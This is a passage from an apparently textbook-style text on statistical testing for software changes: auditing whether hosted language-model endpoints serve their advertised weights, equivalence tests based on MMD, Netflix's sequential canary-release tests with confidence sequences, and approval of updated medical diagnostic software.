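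$$H_0: P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every chosen prompt } x \text{ and every text } y.$$

### Measuring the distance between two sets of texts

Long answers sampled at random almost never repeat, so the auditor cannot simply compare how often each text occurs. Gao and colleagues use partial similarity instead. They line up two answers and count the positions at which the characters match, after padding the shorter answer to full length. Dividing by the length $L$ gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

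$$k(y,y')=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf 1\{y_i=y'_i\}.$$

A function that scores similarity in this way is called a kernel, and this one is the Hamming kernel. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses it to compare the similarity within each source with the similarity between them. Let $y$ and $y'$ be two answers from the published model, and $z$ and $z'$ two from the endpoint. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2=\operatorname{E}[k(y,y')]+\operatorname{E}[k(z,z')]-2\operatorname{E}[k(y,z)].$$

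If the two sources have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

Suppose the published model answers a prompt with "cat", "car" and "can", and the endpoint answers with "cat", "bat" and "hat". Within each set, any two words share two of their three letters, so the average similarity is 2/3. The table gives the similarities between the sets.

| | cat | bat | hat |
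|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **car** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **can** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

These nine numbers average 5/9, so the estimated squared distance is 2/3 + 2/3 − 2 × 5/9 = 2/9, or 0.22.

A *permutation test* shows whether 0.22 is large. If the sources are the same, it doesn't matter which of them produced which word. The analyst therefore pools the six words, splits them into two groups of three in each of the ten possible ways, and recalculates the distance each time. Two splits give 0.22, four give 0.04 and four give −0.15. (The estimate can be negative because it never compares a word with itself.) The p-value is the share of splits with a distance at least as large as the observed one, here 2/10 = 0.2, which is no real evidence of a difference. Three words from each source can't provide much evidence, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. A real audit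 uses many prompts, compares only answers to the same prompt, and tries a random selection of the possible splits.

The Hamming kernel misses some differences between models because it compares each position separately. Suppose one model answers "me" or "by" with equal probability and another answers "my" or "be" with equal probability. The two models never give the same answer, but they use each letter equally often in each position, so the distance between them is zero. Other kernels can detect any difference in principle, but they need many more answers. Gao and colleagues accepted this limitation to get a test that works on small samples.

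### The audit of 31 endpoints

They first tried the test on models with known differences. They ran five models on 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and compared each model with a watermarked version and with versions in 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit formats. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. Power varied widely. The test always detected the 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B but detected the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely more than its 5% rate of false alarms.

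In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, and 11 failed. Besides Wikipedia fragments, the smaller models received programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark and instructions from the UltraChat collection. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the published weights in at least five of ten repeated tests. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The last two columns of the table show how often the same procedure rejected compressed copies that the researchers ran themselves.

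| Model | Endpoints | Failed | 4-bit copy rejected | 8-bit copy rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 9 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7 | 4 | 100% | 12% |
| Llama-3 70B | 8 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 7 | 3 | 100% | 92% |

All four Perplexity endpoints and all four Amazon endpoints failed. Some differences were large. On the Wikipedia task, the squared distance between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the published weights was 0.03, about the same as for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

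A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. The audit cannot rule out that all seven endpoints that passed for Llama-3 8B were running 8-bit copies. The perfect score against 4-bit copies is also less reassuring than it looks, because the copies of the two smaller models probably had some other fault that made them easy to detect. They solved none of the programming tasks, and one wrote nonsense, while the 4-bit model that Kübler and colleagues tested lost less than two points of accuracy. All four endpoints from Together passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang co-founded the company.

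Later work confirms that a complete change of model is easy to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tested 240 ordered pairs of 16 models with 250 requests per audit, and every substitution gave stronger average evidence of a swap than the endpoints serving the claimed model did. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from single-token answers, relying on their tendency to pick some numbers more often than others when asked for a random one. A compressed version of the claimed model is harder to detect.

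### One answer per prompt

A dishonest provider could easily recognise an auditor who sends the same prompt ten times, and answer those requests with the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid repetition by sending 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint once each. They also run the published model 100 times on each prompt.

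They score every answer by how predictable the published model finds its tokens. At each step, the model's most probable token has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. An answer whose tokens have ranks 1, 1, 4 and 2 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39 + 0.69)/4 = 0.52. The analyst then finds the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random. If the endpoint runs the published model, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With $n$ prompts and the shares sorted as $r_{(1)}\le\dots\le r_{(n)}$, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they are from even spacing:

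$$\omega^2=\frac1{12n}+\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\frac{2i-1}{2n}-r_{(i)}\right)^2.$$

A large value is evidence that the endpoint runs something else.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated providers that send only some requests to a compressed model. This makes detection much harder. When one request in five goes to the compressed model, the squared MMD is a twenty-fifth of what it would be if every request did. The table shows each test's power, averaged over shares of requests from 0% to 100%. A test that could not tell the models apart would score about 0.05, its false alarm rate.

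| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, MMD | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank test was more sensitive to all three 4-bit models, hidden instructions and further training, but MMD did slightly better on the 8-bit Llama. No method reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, even with prompts about programming and mathematics. The rank test also requires more from the auditor, who must run the published model 10,000 times and read its token probabilities.

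An experiment on live endpoints exposed a weakness of the Hamming kernel. MMD rejected one provider's Mistral model every time, while the rank test rejected it in only 19% of trials. The provider's software left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position, so almost none matched. When the researchers put the space back, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21%.

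### Why the same weights can give different text

The rounding errors described earlier are harder to remove than a missing space, which is easy to fix once somebody notices it. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give 258, which helps explain why Yuan and colleagues found much less variation at that precision.

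The order of additions can differ between two identical requests because the software divides up the sums according to how many requests it is processing together. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this in 2025 as a main reason endpoints seem random to users. New versions of drivers and software libraries can have the same effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) directly measured the resulting variation in token probabilities for several batch sizes on three Nvidia chips and one Huawei chip.

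When the software samples tokens at random, these small changes slightly alter how often some texts appear, even where no two tokens are nearly tied. An honest endpoint's output distribution can therefore differ slightly from that of the auditor's copy, and may vary with how busy the service is.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, conclude that a difference in inference software, which runs the trained model, can by itself make the MMD test reject equality. They infer this from a large distance at a reputable provider, where other causes are hard to exclude. But controlled experiments cited in *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of another auditing method, also showed that changing this software can change the output while the weights and settings stay fixed. Hardware may have a similar effect. When Zhu and colleagues ran Llama on two kinds of graphics chip, MMD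 rejected equality in 14% of trials, nearly three times its nominal rate. They took this as confirmation that the two setups were equivalent, but a low rejection rate cannot confirm equivalence.

A sensitive test will reject equality once the sample is large enough, even if the true distance is only slightly above zero. In one of Gao and colleagues' comparisons, raising the number of answers per prompt from ten to 50 raised the test's power to detect an 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B from 30% to 96%, although the model and any harm it might do stayed the same. With enough data, other tests could distinguish even the 16-bit version, which their audit accepts as genuine, from the 32-bit version. Accepting both versions is a makeshift way to tolerate one known difference, and a general solution needs a margin for how large the distance may be.

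### Testing whether the distance is small

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, turn the burden of proof around, as Schuirmann did for averages. They use MMD without the square, and their null hypothesis is that the distance is at least a margin $\theta$:

$$H_0:\text{MMD}(P,Q)\ge\theta\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\text{MMD}(P,Q)<\theta.$$

One one-sided test is enough, because a distance cannot be negative.

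They set the critical value in two ways. The first assumes that chance errors in the estimated squared distance are normally distributed, and finds equivalence when the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors below $\theta^2$. This works in large samples with a wide margin. But when the true distance is close to zero, the errors are no longer normal, and the test finds equivalence too often. This is a serious defect because small margins matter most for a replacement.

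The other method uses the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The true distance between two models cannot exceed the distance between the two samples plus the distance from each sample to the model that produced it. Nobody can observe those last two distances, but a *bootstrap* can estimate how large they might be. The computer repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the collected answers, with replacement, and measures how far it lies from the original sample. It does this for both models and adds the two distances. If $\eta$ is the 95th percentile of the sum, the test declares equivalence when

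$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}+\eta<\theta.$$

In experiments on artificial numerical data and images of handwritten digits, this controlled false claims but somewhat reduced statistical power. The method would need further checks before being applied to language models. With the Hamming kernel, it could show only that the outputs being compared have similar character frequencies at each position.

It would also need many more answers than an ordinary audit. Suppose two answers from the same model agree in 80% of positions, counting the padding. For $n$ answers to a prompt, the distance between a sample and its own model is typically about $\sqrt{0.2/n}$. With ten answers from each side, $\eta$ is about 0.28. The margin would have to be larger than 0.28, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was only $\sqrt{0.03} \approx 0.17$ away from Llama-3 8B. With 80 answers from each side, $\eta$ falls to about 0.10 and the measured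 distance between two identical models is about 0.07, so they would just pass at a margin of 0.17. Halving the margin would take four times as many answers.

Liu and Gandy suggest choosing the smallest margin that gives the test a desired power, such as 80%, when the models are identical. In the example, this margin would be about 0.57 with ten answers and 0.20 with 80, so an auditor who collected fewer answers would get a more generous margin. Their formula is useful for planning a sample size, but it is a poor basis for accepting a replacement because the margin depends on how much data the auditor collected, not on what the customer can tolerate.

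### From a distance to a harm

Customers have no natural way to judge whether a distance of 0.17 is acceptable. In principle the mathematics offers a translation. MMD is the largest difference in average score that any function in a certain class can produce. If a harm score $h$ belongs to the class, then

$$\left|\operatorname{E}_Q[h]-\operatorname{E}_P[h]\right|\le\lVert h\rVert\times\text{MMD}(P,Q),$$

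where $\lVert h\rVert$ is a number that depends on the score and the kernel.

For the Hamming kernel, the class contains only scores that add up separate contributions from each position. Whether a program runs or a summary is false depends on how the characters combine, so the inequality does not apply to such harms. Even where it applies, the limit it gives may be too loose to be useful. Suppose a model begins each answer with A for "approve" or D for "decline", and the customer cares only about the approval rate. Then $\lVert h\rVert=\sqrt L$, which is about 32 for texts of 1,000 characters. A distance of 0.17 would limit the change in the approval rate to 5.4, or 540 percentage points, but a rate cannot change by more than 100 points anyway. To guarantee a change of at most 2 points, the distance would have to be below 0.0006, which by the rough calculation above would take nearly six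 million answers to a prompt. An equivalence test on the approval rate itself would need at most about 10,700 answers from each model for an 80% chance of passing if the rates are equal.

The audit shows that distance and performance can be only loosely connected. Across pairs of versions, the squared MMD explained 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy gap on HumanEval, and it did not indicate which version was better. The Llama-3.1 8B endpoint from Fireworks failed the audit, although it solved 68% of the tasks and the 32-bit reference solved 67%. The audit counted the 16-bit reference as genuine, although it solved only 39%. Gao and colleagues recommend treating a large distance as a reason to examine the answers by hand, and these results do not justify relying on it for more than that.

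The share of requests that another model answers is easier to interpret. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates this share, $\epsilon$, for services that may secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. If $\epsilon$ is 3%, the probability of any kind of harmful answer can differ by at most 3 percentage points. This bound does not help with compression, which alters every answer a little instead of replacing a few.

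A customer with one well-defined task should therefore set the margin on that task. The same framework covers this case, because MMD becomes the difference in pass rates when the kernel records only whether an answer passes a check. The distance between texts is more useful when nobody can score the answers or when many customers use one endpoint for different purposes. It can also reveal changes in a model whose weights are secret, if the auditor compares current answers with saved ones. This may reveal a fault in the provider's own service, but it cannot show that the earlier version was the one the provider advertised.

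## A canary release at Netflix watched as data arrive

An auditor of a hosted model can decide in advance how many answers to collect, but a company that releases a new version to its own customers sees results arrive one by one, and a faulty version harms more people the longer the test runs. Many companies therefore start with a *canary release*, in which they send a small, randomly chosen share of live traffic to the new version. They want to watch the results continuously and stop at the first sign of trouble, but an ordinary significance test is valid only if they check the data once.

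*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix dealt with this problem in its streaming application. The application is ordinary software rather than a learned model, but the method applies to any component whose users can be randomly assigned and whose loss the operator can measure soon after each use. For a language model, the loss might be the response time or a failed call to another program.

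### Two faulty releases

Netflix randomly assigned some users to the new version and others to the existing one, and ran both over the same period. One measure it watched was PlayDelay, the number of milliseconds between pressing play and the start of the video.

Lindon and colleagues argue that comparing average delays, though simpler, can miss the delays that matter most. A user with a fast connection hardly notices a small increase, but the same increase may lead a user with a slow connection, who already waits a long time, to cancel. Two versions with the same average delay, like the two delivery components described earlier, can therefore lose different numbers of customers.

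To measure this harm directly, developers would have to agree on how bad each delay is. They can avoid that by comparing the full distributions. Let $F_a(x)$ be the probability that a play starts within $x$ milliseconds on the old version, and $F_b(x)$ the same probability on the new one. If

$$F_b(x)\ge F_a(x)\quad\text{for every }x,$$

the average loss is no higher with the new version under any loss function in which a longer delay never counts as better. Statisticians call this relation stochastic ordering. Netflix used it as the null hypothesis, so an alarm means that for some $x$ the new version starts fewer plays within $x$ milliseconds.

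In the first case study, the p-value fell below 0.01 after about 65 seconds. At 100 seconds, the 99% confidence limits were 11 and 255 milliseconds for the increase in the median delay, and 51 and 635 milliseconds for the increase in the 75th percentile. These results showed that the new version was slower, but the limits were too far apart to show whether the slowdown was trivial or serious.

PlayDelay is measured only when a video starts playing, so a version that failed on slow connections would remove the longest delays from the data and could look faster. Netflix therefore also counts successful starts. In the second case study, a bug stopped videos from playing on multiple devices, and the test compared the time between successful starts in the two versions. The gaps were longer with the new version, and the p-value fell below 0.01 after 11.08 seconds.

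Lindon and colleagues say that the existing tests would have taken 30 minutes or more to find these faults. Those tests would have been slower because they limited when the data could be checked, even though a fixed-sample test needs less evidence at any given moment than one that allows continuous checking. Two successful examples can't show how often the system misses a fault or raises a false alarm in daily use.

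### What repeated looks do to false alarms

Netflix's earlier canary system used tests designed for a single analysis, but developers at the company ran them repeatedly, hoping to catch faults sooner.

Suppose two versions are identical and a team tests for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the data. With normally distributed averages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% over the five looks and 19% over ten equally spaced looks. Five separate experiments would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, but successive looks share most of their data, so their errors tend to occur together. The rate keeps rising as the team adds looks, and a team that never stopped collecting data and testing it would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

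Lindon and colleagues simulated the extreme case, testing after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. They generated 100 pairs of data streams, with both streams in each pair drawn from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, raised a false alarm in 64 of the 100 runs. The Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, did so in 57, and their sequential test did so in none. A hundred runs are too few to distinguish a rate of zero from one of 2 or 3%, but the result is consistent with the method's design, because its 5% limit on false alarms also covers all the data after the 5,000th observation.

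This practice is the peeking described earlier, and it raises the risk of falsely claiming equivalence in the same way.

### From a fair bet to an interval

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains an e-value as the winnings from betting against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis.

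Suppose the null hypothesis is that the two versions fail to play videos at the same rate. The analyst pairs attempts in order of arrival, one from each version, and keeps the pairs in which exactly one attempt failed. If the hypothesis is true, the failure is equally likely to come from either version. The analyst bets against the hypothesis with a starting stake of 1. For each pair kept, the analyst multiplies the stake by 1.5 if the new version failed or by 0.5 if the old version failed. Under the null hypothesis, the multiplier has an expected value of 1, which makes it an e-value.

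The current stake is the product of the results of all the bets so far. If 13 of the first 16 failures were on the new version, the stake is 1.5¹³ × 0.5³ = 24.3. The bettor may also change the size of the bet between rounds, provided that each choice depends only on earlier results (Brannath and Fischer, 2026, *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*).

By *Ville's inequality*, if the null hypothesis is true and the stake starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is 20. To see why, suppose the bettor quits on reaching 20. No rule for quitting can make a fair game profitable on average, so the expected final stake is at most 1. If the probability of reaching 20 is $p$, the expected final stake is at least $20p$, so $p$ is at most 1/20. The analyst can therefore check the stake after every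 observation and reject the hypothesis as soon as it reaches 20.

To get an interval, the analyst plays a separate game against every possible value $m$ of the true difference. At any moment, the interval contains every value whose game has a stake below 20. The game against the true value is fair, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. This series of intervals is called a *confidence sequence*.

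For a difference in averages, let $X_i$ be the $i$th measured difference, normally distributed with variance 1. If its true mean is $m$, then

$$\exp\left(\lambda(X_i-m)-\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right)$$

has an expected value of 1 for any bet size $\lambda$. The best $\lambda$ depends on the unknown true difference, so the analyst spreads the initial stake over many bet sizes, using a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\rho^2$. After $t$ observations, the combined stake is

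$$M_t(m)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{t\rho^2+1}}\exp\left(\frac{\rho^2\left[\sum_{i=1}^t(X_i-m)\right]^2}{2(t\rho^2+1)}\right).$$

Solving $M_t(m)<1/\alpha$ for $m$ gives the normal-mixture confidence sequence, with $\hat\mu_t$ as the average so far and $\hat\sigma_t$ as the estimated standard deviation, which replaces the known value of 1:

$$\hat\mu_t\pm\frac{\hat\sigma_t}{\sqrt t}\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{1}{t\rho^2}\right)\log\frac{t\rho^2+1}{\alpha^2}}.$$

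The analyst must choose $\rho^2$ before seeing the data, because it determines the sample size at which the interval is tightest. The table shows the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval for $\rho^2=0.001$ and unit variance.

| Observations | Fixed-sample 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.116 | 1.87 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 0.0304 | 1.55 |
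| 100,000 | 0.0062 | 0.0104 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0036 | 1.83 |

At 10,000 observations, the confidence sequence is about 55% wider than a fixed-sample interval because it allows looking at any time. It needs 25,000 observations to become as narrow as the fixed-sample interval at 10,000. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) computes a related bound that stays within twice the fixed-sample width over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

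Their guarantees are exact at every sample size but require known limits on how the data behave. Such limits are easy to set for a failure, which is either 0 or 1, but harder for a delay, which has no upper limit. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, justify the version with an estimated standard deviation under weaker conditions, but only as an approximation that improves as data accumulate. *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022) argues that approximately correct interval widths do not by themselves guarantee the error rate. An operator who wants to stop a release within seconds has few observations and should prefer an exact method. Turner and Grünwald (2022) provide one for failure rates in *Exact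 Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond*. It can also test whether two rates differ by a stated amount, which a claim of equivalence requires.

### Bands over the whole distribution

Netflix needed more than an interval for one average, because its null hypothesis concerned every possible delay. For a single look, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides a band around the whole distribution. If $F_n(x)$ is the share of $n$ observed plays that started within $x$ milliseconds, and $F(x)$ is the true probability, then

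$$P\left(\sup_x|F_n(x)-F(x)|>\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\sup_x$ means the largest gap across all delays $x$. With 10,000 plays, there is at least a 95% chance that the observed share is within 1.4 percentage points of the true share at every delay at once.

To allow continuous monitoring, Lindon and colleagues replace $\varepsilon$ with a larger value derived by Howard and Ramdas:

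$$\varepsilon_n=0.85\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(en)+0.8\log(1612/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

For 10,000 plays, this gives a band of 2.8 percentage points on either side, about twice as wide. The same band also gives limits for every quantile. For example, the true 75th percentile lies between the 72.2nd and 77.8th percentiles of the observed delays. Netflix computes a band for each version, with half the error allowance for each, and raises an alarm when the bands separate in the harmful direction. The bands also show developers which delays have changed.

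The bands are least informative about extreme delays, although concern about long delays was a reason for using them. With 10,000 plays, the upper limit for the 99th percentile would be the 101.8th percentile of the observed delays, which does not exist. The bands first give an upper limit at about 78,000 plays. If the new version hangs once in a thousand plays and the old one never does, the two distributions differ by at most 0.001, and at the 5% level the bands would typically separate only after about 34 million plays per version. The simple betting game reaches 1.5⁸ = 25.6 after eight such hangs, or around 8,000 plays of the new version, but a team can use that game only if it has thought of counting hangs. The discussion of rare harmful outputs from a language model covers bounds on the average of the worst losses.

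The bands also assume that plays are independent, but Netflix randomises users, and one user with a slow connection may contribute several long delays. Using one summary value per user would avoid this problem but leave less data in the first few seconds.

### Stopping when the remaining difference is small

A test that can only raise an alarm would run forever on a good release, so Lindon and colleagues added a second stopping rule. Before the test, the developer chooses a tolerance $\tau$ for the largest gap between the two distributions. The test ends in acceptance when the upper confidence limit for that gap falls below $\tau$. The two versions may still differ, but their probabilities of exceeding any given delay differ by less than $\tau$.

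This rule also limits how long the test can last. At the 5% level, the test needs at most about 52,000 plays per version for a tolerance of 5 points, and about 1.3 million for a tolerance of 1 point. By then, either the bands have separated or the remaining difference is within the tolerance. Lindon and colleagues' method guarantees that the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most 5%. However, a version accepted at a tolerance of 1 point could still let one play in a hundred take arbitrarily long.

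The alarm responds to any difference, however small, while acceptance requires a difference below $\tau$. If the true difference is more than half the tolerance, the alarm usually comes before acceptance. With a tolerance of 5 points, a version that differs by 3 would probably fail, even though the developer had declared such a difference irrelevant. That may suit Netflix, which worries that small slowdowns will accumulate over many releases. (The discussion of medical software covers repeated approvals of new versions.) A team willing to accept any difference within the tolerance should raise the alarm only when the lower confidence limit exceeds $\tau$.

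The same approach works for any loss with a confidence sequence. The team declares equivalence as soon as the sequence's current interval lies wholly inside the margin. If the true difference is at or beyond the margin, such an interval cannot contain it. The probability that a 95% confidence sequence ever misses the true value is at most 5%, so the probability of a false declaration is also at most 5%. For non-inferiority, only the limit on the harmful side has to be inside the margin.

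Suppose the margin is 0.04 in the units of the table and the new version's average loss is 0.015 higher after 10,000 observations. The upper end of the sequence is 0.015 + 0.030 = 0.045, so the team cannot declare equivalence yet, but it can continue the test. If the difference is still 0.015 after 15,000 observations, the upper end is just under 0.040, and the team can stop. A team that extended its test this way with an ordinary interval would lose the error guarantee.

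Finding a serious fault usually takes much less data than showing that there is none. Netflix detected the drop in successful starts in 11 seconds, but 11 seconds without an alarm would not have shown that a release was safe.

### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

Koobs and Koning also extend their proposal to report the smallest bound that the data support, described earlier, to data that arrive over time. For a given margin, they run two betting games at once. One bets against the hypothesis that the new component is worse by the margin or more, and the other bets against the hypothesis that it is better by the margin or more. They declare equivalence when both stakes are at least 20 at the same time. The smaller stake is a valid e-value because it can never exceed the stake in the game whose hypothesis is true. This makes TOST valid even when the results are checked repeatedly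 as data arrive.

Playing such a game for every margin produces a curve showing how much evidence supports each one. The team can inspect the curve at any time, but the curve's guarantee depends on what the team fixed before seeing the data.

| Fixed in advance | Chosen from the data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Margin and error level | Stopping time | At most a 5% chance of ever declaring equivalence falsely |
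| Error level | Stopping time and margin | At most a 5% chance that the true difference exceeds the reported bound |
| Neither | Stopping time, margin and error level | The error probability, divided by the reported level, averages at most 1 |

Koobs and Koning state that the guarantee in the last row does not hold separately for each chosen level. Suppose a laboratory reports half of its bounds at the 1% level and half at the 10% level, choosing the level after seeing the data. The bounds at the 1% level could be wrong 2% of the time if those at the 10% level were never wrong, because the ratios of error rate to level, 2 and 0, average 1. A customer who receives one bound labelled 1% therefore cannot assume it has a 1% chance of being wrong.

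None of these guarantees covers the choice of what to measure. If a team tracks ten kinds of loss and reports only the one with the smallest bound, the guarantees don't account for that selection. Customers must still decide whether they can tolerate a difference as large as the bound.

E-values make it easier to combine evidence. If two independent canary releases give e-values of 5 and 6 for the same margin, their product is 30, which passes the threshold of 20 although neither release does alone. If both values come from analyses of the same users, the analyst can only average them, which gives 5.5.

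### When planned looks are better

A team that needs only a few looks at the data can use a *group-sequential design*, which fixes the number of analyses in advance and divides the 5% error among them. *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* makes this point about clinical trials, where a few interim analyses don't justify a method that allows unlimited looks.

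Planning a fixed number of looks can give a much narrower interval than the confidence sequence. Pocock's design for five equally spaced looks requires an estimate 2.41 standard errors from zero at every look, compared with 1.96 for a single test. At a final sample of 10,000 with unit variance, this corresponds to a half-width of 0.024, against 0.030 for the confidence sequence. Because O'Brien and Fleming's design requires about 4.6 standard errors at the first of five looks, it needs only 2.04 at the last. Its final half-width is 0.020, almost the same as with no interim looks. A team that wants unlimited looks can also narrow the sequence by delaying the first look until 10,000 observations, where a method described by Waudby-Smith and colleagues gives a half-width of 0.028.

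Brannath and Fischer show that group-sequential and other adaptive designs are formally equivalent to tests based on e-values, although the two traditions have different aims. Adaptive designs try to use the whole permitted error rate, because leaving any of it unused reduces power. In betting terms, a design that ends without a rejection has lost its entire stake and has nothing left to bet on later data. If an e-value test stops without a rejection at an e-value of 12, the team can collect more data later and continue from 12.

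Planned looks usually work better for a drug trial with results every six months. But in a canary release, a fault may appear within seconds or only when evening traffic begins, and waiting for the next scheduled look exposes more customers to it. Planned looks are better suited to the later stage of a release, when the obvious faults are gone and the team wants to establish equivalence within a narrow margin.

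### When the difference changes during the test

So far the true difference between the versions has stayed fixed. Running both versions at the same time protects the comparison from many outside changes, since a network problem that slows both equally doesn't change the difference between them. But the difference may depend on who is using the service. A version that runs poorly on old televisions may look fine until the owners of those televisions come home in the evening and start watching.

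A confidence sequence can remain valid in this situation, but what it estimates changes. Howard and colleagues define the target as the average of the expected values up to the present. If $\Delta_i$ is the true difference at observation $i$, the sequence covers

$$\bar\Delta_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t\Delta_i,$$

and not the current difference $\Delta_t$. Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove a similar result for their approximate sequences, as long as the variance does not die out too quickly, extreme values are not too common and the variance estimate is accurate in the long run.

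Suppose a team compares two versions on 10,000 requests. The new version does as well as the old on the first 9,000, then scores 5 points lower on the last 1,000. The average loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. If a single measured difference has a standard deviation of 30 points, the confidence sequence with $\rho^2=0.001$ typically runs from about −0.4 to 1.4 points. This is well inside a margin of 2 points, so the team would declare equivalence while the new version is scoring 5 points lower on current requests. The interval does contain the average loss so far, but if the loss continued at 5 points, that average would reach 2 only after 6,000 bad requests in total.

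Conversely, a new version that is worse in the morning and better by the same amount in the afternoon averages out to no difference from the old one by the end of the day. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), which applies confidence sequences to rival forecasts, notes that a single test at one time may not be enough to detect a difference that changes. Continuous monitoring could reveal the morning's loss before the afternoon's gain cancels it.

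Koobs and Koning's sequential tests also remain valid when the process that generates the data changes over time. The null hypothesis is then that the difference stays at or beyond the margin throughout, so rejecting it shows only that the difference was inside the margin at some point, which may not be now.

If the team knew when the change happened, it could solve the problem by starting a new sequence there. In the example, a sequence that used only the last 1,000 requests would run from about 1.5 to 8.5 points, clearly showing a loss. But if the team chooses the starting point after looking at the data, it is peeking again. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, give a method that doesn't require choosing a starting point. At each moment, it builds one sequence forwards from the start of the data and another backwards from the newest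 observation. If the two no longer overlap, the data are inconsistent with a constant value, and the method reports a change. It detects larger increases in loss faster. It guarantees a long average time between false alarms, rather than a small probability of ever raising one.

Once the new version has fully replaced the old one, there is no control group. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes how to monitor a learned model in this situation by comparing its loss in use with its loss on the original test data. The method raises an alarm only if the loss has increased by more than a tolerated amount, because many changes in the inputs do no harm. Without a control group, however, we cannot tell from an alarm whether the old version would have done better on the new inputs.

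Such monitoring also requires knowing whether each output was right, and for many learned models the correct answers arrive late or never. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on this work. "Prediction-powered" refers to a family of methods that combine a few true labels with many machine-made ones. Schirmer and colleagues (2025) studied models that keep adapting to new inputs after release, so the component itself changes while the operator monitors it.

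Netflix's count of successful starts also relies on the gaps between starts keeping the same distribution throughout the test. That is a reasonable assumption for a busy service over a few seconds. For a rarely used device, the test may run for hours while viewing habits change, and Lindon and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption would then probably fail. They don't know how much this would affect the error rate, since both versions are exposed to the same change. They suggest comparing each version's share of the total events instead, which remains valid when overall traffic rises and falls.

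## Medical software that is updated again and again

Netflix's test ends when the team accepts or rejects one new version. An accepted version becomes the old one in the next comparison, and a maker that updates its product every few months will run many comparisons over the years. Over many comparisons of diagnostic software, small losses that each pass a test can add up to a large one, and a maker that keeps testing on the same patients' records may gradually fit its software to those records.

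*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) gives the example of ContaCT, a program that looks for a blocked large artery in CT images of the brain and alerts a specialist if it suspects one. In the maker's evaluation, its sensitivity (the share of patients with a blockage that it flagged) was 87%, and its specificity (the share of patients without one that it did not flag) was 89%. The FDA allowed it onto the market in 2018. The agency then approved only "locked" algorithms, so a maker that wanted to retrain its model on more images had to apply for another review.

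### What a change plan contains

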